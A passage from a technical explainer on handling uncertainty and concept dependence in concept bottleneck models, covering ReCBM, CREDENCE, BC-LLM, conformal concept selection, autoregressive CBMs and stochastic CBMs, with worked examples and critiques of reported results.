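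Suppose that the model gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.3 with a u of 1, but is fairly sure of "yellow primary colour", at 0.95. For simplicity, let this be the only related concept:

1. The source gate determines how much "yellow primary colour" counts. It is high if the concept has a low u and agrees with its own reliable neighbours. Let it be 0.9.
2. The evidence for a yellow belly is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.83. The evidence against it is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.05, or 0.04. The proposed probability is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.04), or 0.95.
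3. The total evidence m of 0.87 limits the size of the step through the factor m/(m + 1), which is 0.47 here.
4. The receiver gate lets the belly move further if its own u is high or if it contradicts a well-supported proposal. If this gate and the learned step size multiply to 0.5, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in one round.
5. After ten such rounds, the number used for CUB, it reaches 0.90. An anchor gate then mixes in the original prediction if it was reliable and had little support from related concepts. With a u of 1, the original 0.3 gets no weight.

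The implication table does not quite capture logical implication, because its formula also counts the absence of the first concept as evidence against the second. One of its strongest entries on CUB leads from "yellow forehead" to "perching-like shape", so the absence of a yellow forehead counts against that shape, although many perching birds have foreheads of other colours.

Sui and colleagues tested the model on CUB, white blood cell images and artificial data. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the concept predictions, either by setting them to a neutral probability of 0.5 or by reversing them. The table shows accuracy averaged over all corruption levels and all three datasets.

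| Corruption | Accuracy of | ReCBM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Concepts | 86.6% | 64.7% (ProbCBM) |
| Neutral | Labels | 73.7% | 70.5% (jointly trained CBM) |
| Reversed | Concepts | 76.0% | 56.4% (SCBM) |
| Reversed | Labels | 57.6% | 36.1% (SCBM) |

The gates matter most when the wrong concepts are misleading. With half of the CUB concepts reversed, ReCBM identified 40.1% of the birds with the gates and 0.3% without them. When half of the concepts were neutral, the relations raised concept accuracy from 58.0% to 91.5% but species accuracy only from 66.2% to 67.3%, so the filled-in concepts added little that was useful to the label predictor.

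Sui and colleagues set u to 1 for every corrupted concept, which gave ReCBM the location of each error, so these tests do not show that it can find its own errors. A standard CBM has no way to use this information. Reversing the marked concepts again would have undone all the reversals. A harder test would leave u as the network predicted it and count how many natural errors the refinement corrects and how many new errors it introduces.

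The same experiments support a new kind of intervention, in which a person marks a concept as unreliable without giving the correct value. Accuracy rose as Sui and colleagues marked more of the reversed concepts. This could help a user who sees that a leg is hidden but doesn't know its colour.

### Probability intervals and two kinds of doubt

With a Beta distribution, the model must still assign a plausibility to each probability. A credal set is a set of probabilities without such weights, and for a yes-or-no concept it is usually an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8. CREDENCE, a credal CBM published by Mukherjee and colleagues in April 2026, computes its intervals from five small concept predictors, or heads, attached to one frozen language model. The heads differ in size and dropout rate so that they do not all learn the same thing. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the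 five heads' probabilities.

A linear label predictor turns these intervals into a range for each label's score. Suppose a label gives "good food" a weight of 2 and "noisy" a weight of −1, and their intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.5. The lowest score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the highest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. These limits are exact if the concepts can vary independently within their intervals. However, a concept's interval may not contain its true probability, and adding more heads can widen an interval but never narrow it.

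CREDENCE measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the five probabilities, and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate head trained to predict annotator disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two uncertainties cannot merge into one score because they come from different parameters. That claim is too strong, since both depend on the same encoding of the text, but the experiments suggest that the two uncertainties measure different things.

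The main test uses CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators could answer "unknown", and did for 52% of the labels. The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of "unknown" answers, against 0.356 for the best earlier method. The epistemic score had a correlation of 0.287 with errors, against 0.189 for an ordinary ensemble of CBMs. Increasing the number of heads from 3 to 15 raised the correlation with errors from 0.189 to 0.312 and left the aleatoric correlation almost unchanged. Removing the aleatoric head had the opposite effect.

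Much of CREDENCE's advantage in predicting disagreement comes from its training labels, which included "unknown" answers that the other methods did not learn from. Without the aleatoric head, its correlation fell to 0.356, the same as the best of the other methods. A version trained without annotators' disagreement reached 0.523. The correlation was also weaker on other data, at about 0.2 for GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels. Many of the "unknown" answers probably mean that a review never mentions noise, which is closer to a hidden belly than to a sentence that readers interpret differently.

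Mukherjee and colleagues call each kind of uncertainty high if it is above the median, and recommend a different action for each combination:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Recommended action | Accuracy on CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

Collecting data makes sense for reviews such as "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible.", which is clear to a reader but which the model got wrong. The stated reason for sending other reviews to a person is that people may legitimately disagree about them. Doing so is harder to justify as a way of preventing mistakes, because the model was most accurate on those reviews, even more so than on the ones it should handle alone. An organisation that mainly wants fewer errors would do better to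 check the reviews with high epistemic uncertainty.

The experiment on corrections suggests the opposite, but it is difficult to interpret. Setting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty to their true values raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so both rules should have corrected all of them in each review. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset with 20 concepts, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points. A language model supplied the concept labels for SST-2, so the aleatoric head had no disagreement among people to learn from.

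### A distribution over which concepts to use

All these models take the list of concepts as given. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will be readmitted has no such list, and it could ask a practically unlimited number of questions about a patient's notes. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari et al., 2024) introduced BC-LLM, which infers a posterior over sets of K concepts. Each concept is a question, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers. A large language model both proposes the questions and answers them.

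BC-LLM explores the possible sets by changing one concept at a time. The language model first extracts short key phrases from every note or image, and from these it proposes a first set of K concepts. The method then repeats the following steps:

1. Remove one concept from the current set, and choose a random part of the data, for example half.
2. Find the key phrases that best predict the label in that half, beyond what the remaining concepts already explain.
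3. Show these phrases to the language model and ask it for several replacements, each with a probability.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for all the notes or images.
5. Use the other half of the data to decide whether a replacement should enter the set.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

min( 1, p(held-out labels | new set) / p(held-out labels | old set) ),

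where both models have already learned from the half that the language model saw. A replacement that makes the held-out labels more probable always enters. One that makes them half as probable enters half of the time, which keeps the search from settling on the first good set.

The split is a compromise between two simpler methods. If the language model proposed concepts without any data, most would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. If it were given all the data, and its proposals were treated as draws from the true posterior, the formula would accept every proposal and leave the model's mistakes uncorrected.

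Feng and colleagues prove two results about the procedure's long-run distribution. First, it is the correct posterior if the language model's proposals are consistent with some fixed prior, an assumption they concede real language models satisfy only approximately. Second, even without that assumption, the distribution concentrates on the concept sets that predict the label best as the number of independent examples grows, under certain regularity conditions.

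That guarantee assumes unlimited data and a search that runs long enough to converge, whereas the experiments used only five rounds. "Best" means most predictive when the language model answers the questions, so if the model systematically misreads one, the method may prefer a different question that predicts better. Selection does not show that a concept causes the outcome.

The clearest test used real clinical notes with outcomes simulated from five known concepts: alcohol, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a CBM given the five true questions. The posterior remained divided among several versions of the smoking question, as it should, because the data could hardly distinguish them.

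Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on 37 CUB tasks, each of which required distinguishing the species within one family. They did not tell the language model that the labels were bird species. BC-LLM reached 68.0% accuracy, against 65.8% for a CBM with the human-annotated attributes and 66.4% for a standard image network with a retrained final layer. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so it is safer to conclude that BC-LLM matched them with at most ten concepts per task. For species missing from its training data, BC-LLM spread its probability more widely than the other CBMs did, but less widely than the image network.

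For heart failure patients, adding four concepts from the notes to a hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who was not. With 500 test patients, the 95% interval around 0.64 ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain. Four clinicians gave BC-LLM's concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods' concepts.

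A related method keeps the list of concepts fixed and puts the distribution over how much each one matters. U-ACE, by Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, is not a CBM but explains a network that someone has already trained. It fits a linear regression from concept scores to the network's label scores. The prior for the weight of concept k is

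wₖ ~ N(0, λ/εₖ²),

where εₖ is the average noise in that concept's score and λ is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the noise cuts the prior variance to a quarter, which pulls the weight of an unreliable concept towards zero.

This made the explanations more stable. Piratla and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two different image collections. Between the two, the importance U-ACE gave a concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for other methods. For 40 kinds of object with a known misleading cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats, U-ACE ranked the cue among the top ten concepts in 25 cases, while two other methods did so in 22 and 14. A weight near zero can mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the method could not measure it, so the estimate should be reported with its error range.

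### What a conformal guarantee covers

When language models supply the training labels for concepts, some of those labels will be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, February 2026) applies conformal methods to these labels. Such methods use held-out examples to set a threshold that guarantees the average loss on new examples stays below a chosen level, without assuming a particular distribution of the data.

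GPT-3 first lists candidate concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in each image and reports its confidence. The method keeps a concept if that confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts. Three losses, all computed from the similarity of embeddings, measure the quality of the set that remains:

- Discriminability compares how well the image matches the kept concepts with how well it matches those of other classes.
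- Coverage measures how closely the kept concepts represent the full list for the class.
- Diversity penalises sets with little variety.

For each loss, Li and Huai choose the smallest λ for which

average loss on N calibration images ≤ α − (1 − α)/N,

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. With α at 0.2 and 1,000 images, the limit is 0.1992. They then use the largest of the three values of λ. In the experiments, α was 0.7 for discriminability and 0.2 for the other two.

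The theorem guarantees that the expected value of each loss on a new image is at most its α. The new image must be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. Photographs from a different camera or region could violate this condition. The bound is an average over images, so the sets can still be poor for particular images or for an entire rare species.

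The guarantee also does not ensure that any concept is true. All three losses can only stay the same or fall when a set grows, so adding "yellow eyes" to the set for a bird with black eyes would never violate the bound. The method did remove a false "yellow eyes" in an example from Li and Huai, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Nor does it cover the accuracy of the CBM trained on these labels or the concepts that the CBM predicts.

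The resulting CBM identified 75.5% of the birds in CUB, compared with 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods. Its accuracy on the worst class was 25%, compared with 20%, but it fell to the same 20% without the extra training images that Li and Huai made by pasting rare concepts into other pictures. A guarantee about whether the concepts are correct would require a loss that counts false ones, and therefore calibration images whose concepts people had checked.

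## Predicting concepts one after another

ReCBM first predicts each concept separately and then adjusts the predictions using tables of pairwise relations between concepts. The autoregressive CBM, which Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes relations between concepts into account from the start. It predicts the concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction depends on the photograph and the values of all earlier concepts.

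### The chain rule

For three concepts, the model computes the joint distribution as

p(c₁, c₂, c₃ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂),

and each further concept adds one factor. This is the chain rule of probability. It follows from the definition of conditional probability: the probability that two concepts are both present is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying the definition again brings in a third concept, and so on. No step assumes anything about how the concepts depend on each other, so every joint distribution can take this form, with the concepts in any order.

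For the blurred animal, the model might predict "fur" first, with a probability of 0.5. "Scales" then has a probability of 0 if the animal has fur and 1 if it does not. This correctly gives the impossible combinations a probability of 0 and the other two 0.5 each.

The chain rule is exact, but a trained model only approximates it. For a single photograph, the last of the 112 factors could take a different value for each of the 2¹¹¹ combinations of earlier concepts, and a small neural network has to estimate all of these values.

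Havasi and colleagues designed the model for hard bottlenecks, which need it more than soft ones because they pass on sampled lists of concepts, including any impossible ones. (For concept sets that omit relevant information, the same paper proposes a side channel of unnamed concepts.)

The structure comes from classifier chains, which Read, Pfahringer and colleagues tested on many datasets in *Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2011). A classifier chain has one yes-or-no classifier per label, and each classifier receives the predictions of the earlier ones as extra inputs.

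### Training and sampling

In the CUB version, a large image network processes the photograph once. Each concept has its own two-layer network with 50 hidden units, which receives the output of the image network and the values of the earlier concepts. The concept loss is

−Σₖ ln p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁),

with the true labels for all the concepts. Because the earlier values are known during training, no network has to wait for another, and a computer can evaluate all 112 terms at once. The label predictor learns separately, from the true concepts.

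For a new photograph, the earlier values are unknown, so the model draws a 0 or 1 for the first concept from its predicted probability, gives that value to the second network, draws the second concept, and continues through the last one. Like other hard models, it runs the label predictor on many lists of drawn values, here 200, and averages the results.

### When a person corrects a late concept

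Suppose the model predicts "yellow breast" first, with a probability of 0.4. It then predicts "yellow belly", with a probability of 0.9 if the breast is yellow and 0.2 if it is not.

| Combination | Probability | After a user sets the belly to yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Breast and belly yellow | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Only the breast yellow | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Only the belly yellow | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.25 |
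| Neither yellow | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 |

Correcting the breast color only requires setting it to yellow and letting the model predict the later concepts as usual. The probability of a yellow belly then rises from 0.48 to 0.9.

Correcting the belly is harder, because the model draws a value for the breast before the belly. A yellow belly is evidence for a yellow breast, but if the model only overwrote the belly, the probability of a yellow breast would stay at 0.4. The two combinations that are still possible have a total probability of 0.48, and the one with a yellow breast accounts for 0.36 of it, so the probability of a yellow breast should rise to 0.75.

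With two concepts, one can read this off the table. If a user corrects the last of 112 concepts, the table has 2¹¹¹ remaining rows, so Havasi and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws lists from a convenient distribution and then reweights them:

1. Start a new list with a weight of 1 and go through the concepts in order.
2. If nobody has corrected the concept, draw its value as usual.
3. If a user has corrected it, insert the corrected value. Multiply the weight by the probability that the model gave this value, considering the earlier concepts on the list.
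4. Run the label predictor on the finished list.
5. After M lists, take the weighted average of the label predictions:

p(y | x, corrections) ≈ Σₘ wₘ p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾) / Σₘ wₘ

Out of 200 lists in the example, about 80 have a yellow breast and get a weight of 0.9, and the other 120 or so get a weight of 0.2. The total weights are 72 and 24, so the lists with a yellow breast have 72/96 = 0.75 of the weight. The weights are needed because step 3 inserts the yellow belly into every list, including those where the model gave it a low probability.

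This works badly if the model rarely draws the earlier values that fit the corrections. Suppose "yellow primary colour" comes first and the model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.01. A user then confirms ten later concepts, each of which independently has a probability of 0.9 for yellow birds and 0.2 for others. The probability of a yellow primary colour should now be above 0.999. But only about two of the 200 lists will contain it, and in 13% of attempts none will, which makes the estimate 0.

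A common check for importance sampling is whether a few samples have nearly all the weight. This check would miss the failure here, because all 200 lists have the same weight of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The low average weight is a better warning, since it estimates the probability the model assigned to the corrections. Low weights are likely to be common in practice, because people mostly correct concepts that the model got wrong. The problem does not arise if the corrected concepts all come first in the order, because every list then has the same earlier values and the same weight.

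### Results for birds and hospital patients

Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which doctors use to spot patients who are getting worse. The data covered 17,289 patients and nearly 800,000 time points, with 13 input measurements and 22 concepts. The concept "mild fever" adds 1 to the score, and "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure) adds 3. The records contain no concept labels, so Havasi and colleagues generated them from the vital signs.

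Concept accuracy in this table is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right at once.

| Model | Concepts, hospital | Score, hospital | Concepts, CUB | Species, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
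| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model had the best concept accuracy on both datasets, and its accuracy at identifying birds was within one percentage point of the best soft model's. The joint model with the smallest λ shows the effect of leakage most clearly, since it identified 82.1% of the birds but almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly.

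Some of the differences do not come from the architecture. The hard model without autoregression and the independently trained soft model both predict concepts separately and learn them from the concept labels alone, so their concept accuracy should be about the same, as it is on the hospital data. On CUB there is a 20-point gap, much of it probably because the hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and the soft one for only 60. The hard models also had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones had a linear one.

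Comparing the two hard models is fairer, although the autoregressive one was trained for 200 epochs. Autoregression raised concept accuracy by 13.4 points on CUB and 2.3 points on the hospital data, and label accuracy by about 2 points on both.

The model can get many more complete lists right without getting many more individual concepts right. When Galliamov and colleagues retrained several models on CUB in 2026, the autoregressive CBM got 95.6% of the individual concepts right, the same as ordinary hard and soft CBMs. Yet it identified 76.1% of the birds, compared with 65.0% for the better hard CBM and 70.8% for the better soft one. Modelling the dependence may concentrate the errors in fewer photographs, so that more lists describe a real species. The benefit varies with the setup, however, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues found a lead of only 1.5 points over a hard CBM on CUB.

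Havasi and colleagues also simulated a user who corrects whole groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours or everything derived from blood pressure. After corrections, the autoregressive model was the most accurate on both datasets. The soft models with sequential or joint training quickly got worse, and they still made mistakes when the user supplied every concept. The corrections seem to have followed the order in which the autoregressive model predicts concepts, which is the easy case for importance sampling.

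### The order of the concepts

To test the harder case, Havasi and colleagues trained a second model with the concepts in reverse order, so that the first corrections concerned the concepts it predicted last. Corrections still worked, but on CUB the reversed model did slightly worse than the original after corrections to ten groups. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 1,000 did not remove the gap. They suggest that the original order may be easier to learn.

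The chain rule allows any order, but the order can affect what a network learns. Deciding whether a bird is mainly yellow and then predicting the colour of each part may be easier than starting with the colour of the forehead. With 112 concepts, there are too many orders to try them all. *Label Cluster Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) describes a standard remedy for classifier chains, which is to train several chains with different orders and combine their predictions, though this multiplies the computation.

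Another option is to train all the classifiers in a chain together. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) tested this in simulations. The jointly trained chain consistently beat an ordinary one, even with the labels in reverse order, but when the labels depended only weakly on each other, both did about as well as separate classifiers.

### Errors that carry forward

During training, each network receives the true values of the earlier concepts, but for a new photograph it receives predicted values, which may be wrong. *Rectifying classifier chains for multi-label classification* points out that a single error can therefore spread along the whole chain and even grow.

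Sampling reduces this risk. If the chain passed on only the most likely value of each concept, it would treat the breast as not yellow, since 0.4 is below one half, and would then give the belly a probability of 0.2. Averaging over many samples gives the correct 0.48. Sampling does not help if the model is confidently wrong about an early concept.

CUB's training data contain so few combinations of concepts that one unlucky draw early on can produce a combination the later networks were never trained on.

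### Slow predictions

Vandenhirtz and colleagues timed the models on CUB in 2024. Because the autoregressive CBM has to draw 112 concepts in sequence, it took about 15 times as long to process the test images as a hard CBM without autoregression. A training epoch took the same time for both models.

Havasi and colleagues also found that autoregression slowed training. An epoch on CUB took 83 seconds with autoregression and 51 without, which comes to about 4.6 hours of training in total, compared with 2.1. On the hospital data, where the main network is tiny, an epoch took more than six times as long with autoregression.

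Slow sampling also makes joint training impractical, because the concepts would have to be drawn in sequence at every training step. The label predictor therefore trains on true concepts and never learns to handle the concept predictor's mistakes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect this is why corrections at first made the model less accurate on CIFAR-100, an image dataset for which they used 892 noisy concepts labelled by CLIP.

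### Language models and models without a fixed order

A language model can also predict concepts one after another, by writing a list of those that apply. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis et al., 2025) examines how Llama 3 models list the emotions in short texts. At each step, the larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one emotion, even if they went on to name others. On a set of tweets, the emotion with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one listed in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

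These probabilities describe which label comes next and have to add up to 1, so two obvious emotions cannot both get 0.95. The probabilities therefore don't measure how confident the model is in each emotion. An autoregressive CBM avoids this problem by predicting "present" or "absent" for every concept.

Ma and colleagues tried to recover better probabilities and compared them with the share of annotators who had chosen each emotion. When they took each label's highest probability across all steps of the largest Llama model, the differences for seven groups of emotions added up to 1.27. The total was 0.63 for BERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task.

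Other models don't predict concepts in a fixed order. Masked diffusion models start with every value hidden and reveal the values over several steps. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) applies this to concepts that a known program turns into a label. At each step, the network predicts all the hidden concepts independently of each other, given the input and the concepts already revealed, so the dependence between concepts comes from the sequence of steps. If one step reveals "fur", the next can rule out "scales", but if the model reveals both concepts in the same step, it can again produce impossible combinations. Revealing more concepts per step therefore makes sampling faster but less accurate.

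Such a model could also simplify corrections. It could treat a corrected concept as revealed from the start, whatever the concept's position on the list, so importance weights would be unnecessary.

The drawback is that the network has to learn to predict each concept from any selection of the others. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) found that, on text, a model trained on all orders learned much more slowly at first than one that always read from left to right. Even a single random order was slower to learn than left to right. Concepts have no natural reading order, so a fixed order may help less with them than with text.

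## Gaussian concept logits with a learned covariance

An autoregressive model has to predict concepts one at a time and reweight its samples when a user corrects a concept late in the order. The stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoids both problems by drawing the logits of all the concepts together from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. When some of the logits become known, one formula updates all the others, whatever their order.

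The idea comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. When the edge of a tumour is uncertain, the network should move the whole edge in or out instead of labelling each pixel independently. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) achieved this by giving the pixels' logits a joint normal distribution.

### Logits that move together

For a photograph x, the SCBM predicts a vector of means μ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ(x). It then samples twice, first the logits η and then the concepts:

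η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

cᵢ = 1 with probability sigmoid(ηᵢ), otherwise 0

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the logits, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs of logits. Given the logits, the model draws each concept independently, so all dependence between concepts comes from the logits.

Suppose the logits of "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" have means of −0.5 and −0.3, a variance of 4 each, and a covariance of 3. Their correlation is then 3/4.

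A network cannot output just any numbers as a covariance matrix. With two variances of 1 and a covariance of 2, for instance, the difference between the logits would have a variance of 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, which is impossible. The SCBM therefore predicts a Cholesky factor L, a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, and computes Σ = LLᵀ. If the diagonal of L is positive, the result is always a valid covariance matrix. In the example, L has the rows (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.32), and the model samples the logits from two independent standard normal numbers, ε₁ and ε₂:

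η₁ = −0.5 + 2ε₁

η₂ = −0.3 + 1.5ε₁ + 1.32ε₂

A high ε₁ raises both logits, which is how the model makes yellow breasts and yellow bellies occur together.

A public implementation, PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.encoders.stochastic*, predicts the entries of L with a single linear layer. It keeps the diagonal positive with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), and multiplies the layer's initial weights by 0.01 because the inverse of Σ could otherwise become very large at the beginning of training.

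The second round of sampling weakens the dependence. The two logits have a correlation of 0.75, but the resulting zeros and ones have a correlation of only about 0.28, because each concept is still drawn separately.

### Training the covariance

The probability of a full list of concepts is an average over all possible logits. No exact formula exists for this average, so the model estimates it from M samples:

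p(c | x) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾)

The concept loss is the negative logarithm of this estimate. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used 100 samples, although 10 also worked well.

The model multiplies within each sample before it averages, and this is what teaches it which concepts go together. Suppose that a bird's breast and belly are both yellow, and that there are only two samples:

| Probabilities in sample 1 | Probabilities in sample 2 | Estimated p(both yellow) | Loss |
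|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each concept has an average probability of 0.5 in every row, so the ordinary concept loss, which scores the concepts one by one, would be the same for every row. The joint loss is lowest when the two logits rise and fall together.

Each logit sample is μ + Lε, and the network has no influence on ε, so μ and L can be trained with ordinary gradients. The concept values are harder to train through because they are sampled as zeros and ones. A tiny change in a logit usually doesn't change the sampled value, so the gradient is zero and the label loss could not train the concept predictor. The SCBM therefore uses a straight-through gradient, in which the label predictor receives the sampled zeros and ones but the backward pass uses the gradient of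 a smooth approximation to the draw. This gradient is not exact, but it allows joint training with a hard bottleneck.

The last part of the loss discourages unnecessary dependence:

concept loss + λ₁ × label loss + λ₂ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ |(Σ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ|

Here Σ⁻¹ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in it means that two logits are independent once all the others are known. For example, if the colours of a bird's breast and belly both follow its primary colour, their logits have a positive covariance, but the precision matrix can have a zero for the pair. The penalty favours linking the yellow parts through the primary colour over linking every pair of them directly.

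The formula in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' paper sums the signed entries. Taken literally, it would favor positive correlations, since negative off-diagonal entries, such as the −3/7 for the breast and belly, lower the sum. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses absolute values, as above, and so does the graphical lasso, the statistical method that inspired the penalty. The strength of the penalty made little difference on CUB, although the version that predicts a covariance for each photograph overfitted slightly without the penalty.

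### One covariance for all photographs or one for each

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested two versions. The global SCBM learns a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset, and only the means depend on the photograph. The amortised SCBM predicts a new matrix for each photograph.

The difference between an amortised and a global covariance matters when part of the bird is hidden. If the belly is in full view, learning the colour of the breast should hardly change the prediction for the belly. If the belly is out of view, the breast may be the best available evidence. An amortised covariance can be small when the belly is visible and large when it is hidden, while a global covariance is the same for both images.

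On the other hand, a person can inspect a global matrix, because a single chart shows all the relations the model has learned among the 112 bird concepts. The amortised version has a separate chart for every photograph.

This table shows label accuracy before any corrections, averaged over ten training runs. The synthetic data have 100 concepts and two classes.

| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
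|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 58.4% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| CEM | 58.0% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 59.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Global SCBM | 58.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Amortised SCBM | 59.0% | 69.9% | 71.7% |

The amortised SCBM beat the hard CBM by one or two points on the image datasets, and by less on the synthetic data. CEM had the highest label accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the lowest concept accuracy, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest may be due to leakage. Both SCBMs were as fast as a hard CBM. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the amortised version unless there is good reason to think the dependencies are the same for all inputs.

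### Passing a correction on

Let S be the set of concepts a user has corrected and R the remaining ones. If η′ stands for the new logits of the corrected concepts, the remaining logits have a normal distribution with

mean: μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

covariance: Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The subscripts select parts of the original means and covariance matrix. For example, Σ_RS contains the covariances between remaining and corrected concepts. With one corrected concept and one remaining concept, the formulas become

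new mean = μ₂ + (covariance / variance₁) × (η′₁ − μ₁)

new variance = variance₂ − covariance² / variance₁

Raising the breast logit by 1 therefore raises the mean belly logit by 3/4, and fixing the breast logit reduces the variance of the belly logit from 4 to 1.75. The formula also works in the other direction. The model draws the remaining concepts from the new distribution and passes them to the label predictor, along with the corrected concepts, which are set to exactly 0 or 1.

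### Choosing a logit for the corrected concept

The formula requires a finite value for η′, but the user has only said that the breast is yellow. A standard CBM that passes on logits also requires a finite value, but the choice affects only its label predictor. In an SCBM, it also determines how much the predictions for the other concepts change.

Koh and colleagues called their rule of using the 5th or 95th percentile ad hoc. With a covariance, the rule can push other concepts the wrong way. Suppose the model is already confident that the breast is yellow, with a logit of 4, and the 95th percentile is 3. When the user confirms that the breast is yellow, the rule lowers the breast logit from 4 to 3 and the mean belly logit falls by 0.75, so the confirmation counts as evidence against a yellow belly.

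Rare concepts could have a worse problem. If only 3% of the training photographs show a concept, even the 95th percentile of its logits may mean the concept is probably absent.

This may explain a result in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which used percentiles and corrected concepts in random order. On AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the AUC of the SCBM's concept predictions. The model was already very accurate there, so many corrections must have confirmed confident predictions, but the paper does not test this explanation.

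Vandenhirtz and colleagues set two requirements for the new logit. It should make the user's answer more probable than before, and it should not be so far from the prediction that the model disregards everything it saw in the photograph. They therefore search within a region that contains 99% of the model's distribution for the corrected logits:

(η′_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S) ≤ χ²

The limit χ² comes from the chi-squared distribution and grows with the number of corrected concepts, from 6.63 for one concept to 23.2 for ten. Within this region, an optimiser searches for the logits that make the user's answers most probable. It can only raise the logits of concepts the user marked as present and only lower those of concepts marked as absent.

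For a single concept, the solution is always at the edge of the region, √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. With several corrections, the concepts share the available distance, and the optimiser gives more of it to badly predicted concepts because they have the most probability to gain.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of setting the logit on CUB. The table shows species accuracy averaged over a long series of corrections in random order. A plain CBM scored 89.3%.

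| Logit of the corrected concept | Global SCBM | Amortised SCBM |
|---|---|---|
| Probability very close to 0 or 1 | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Probability of 0.05 or 0.95 | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| 5th or 95th percentile | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| Edge of the 99% region | 89.6% | 92.0% |

With a fixed probability of 0.95, the global SCBM performed worse than a model with no propagation. This fits the example above, because many randomly chosen concepts already have a probability beyond 0.95, and correcting them moves them back to that value. The drop in performance was much smaller when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first.

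Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that their confidence region worked better than percentiles on CUB when they intervened on the most uncertain concepts first. Hoffmann and colleagues found no single best rule. The region often gave the best concept accuracy, but setting concepts to values very close to 0 or 1 usually gave equal or better species accuracy.

### A jump from 0.43 to 0.97

In the example, the user now confirms the yellow breast:

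1. The standard deviation of the breast logit is 2, so the edge of the region lies 2.58 × 2 = 5.15 above the mean.
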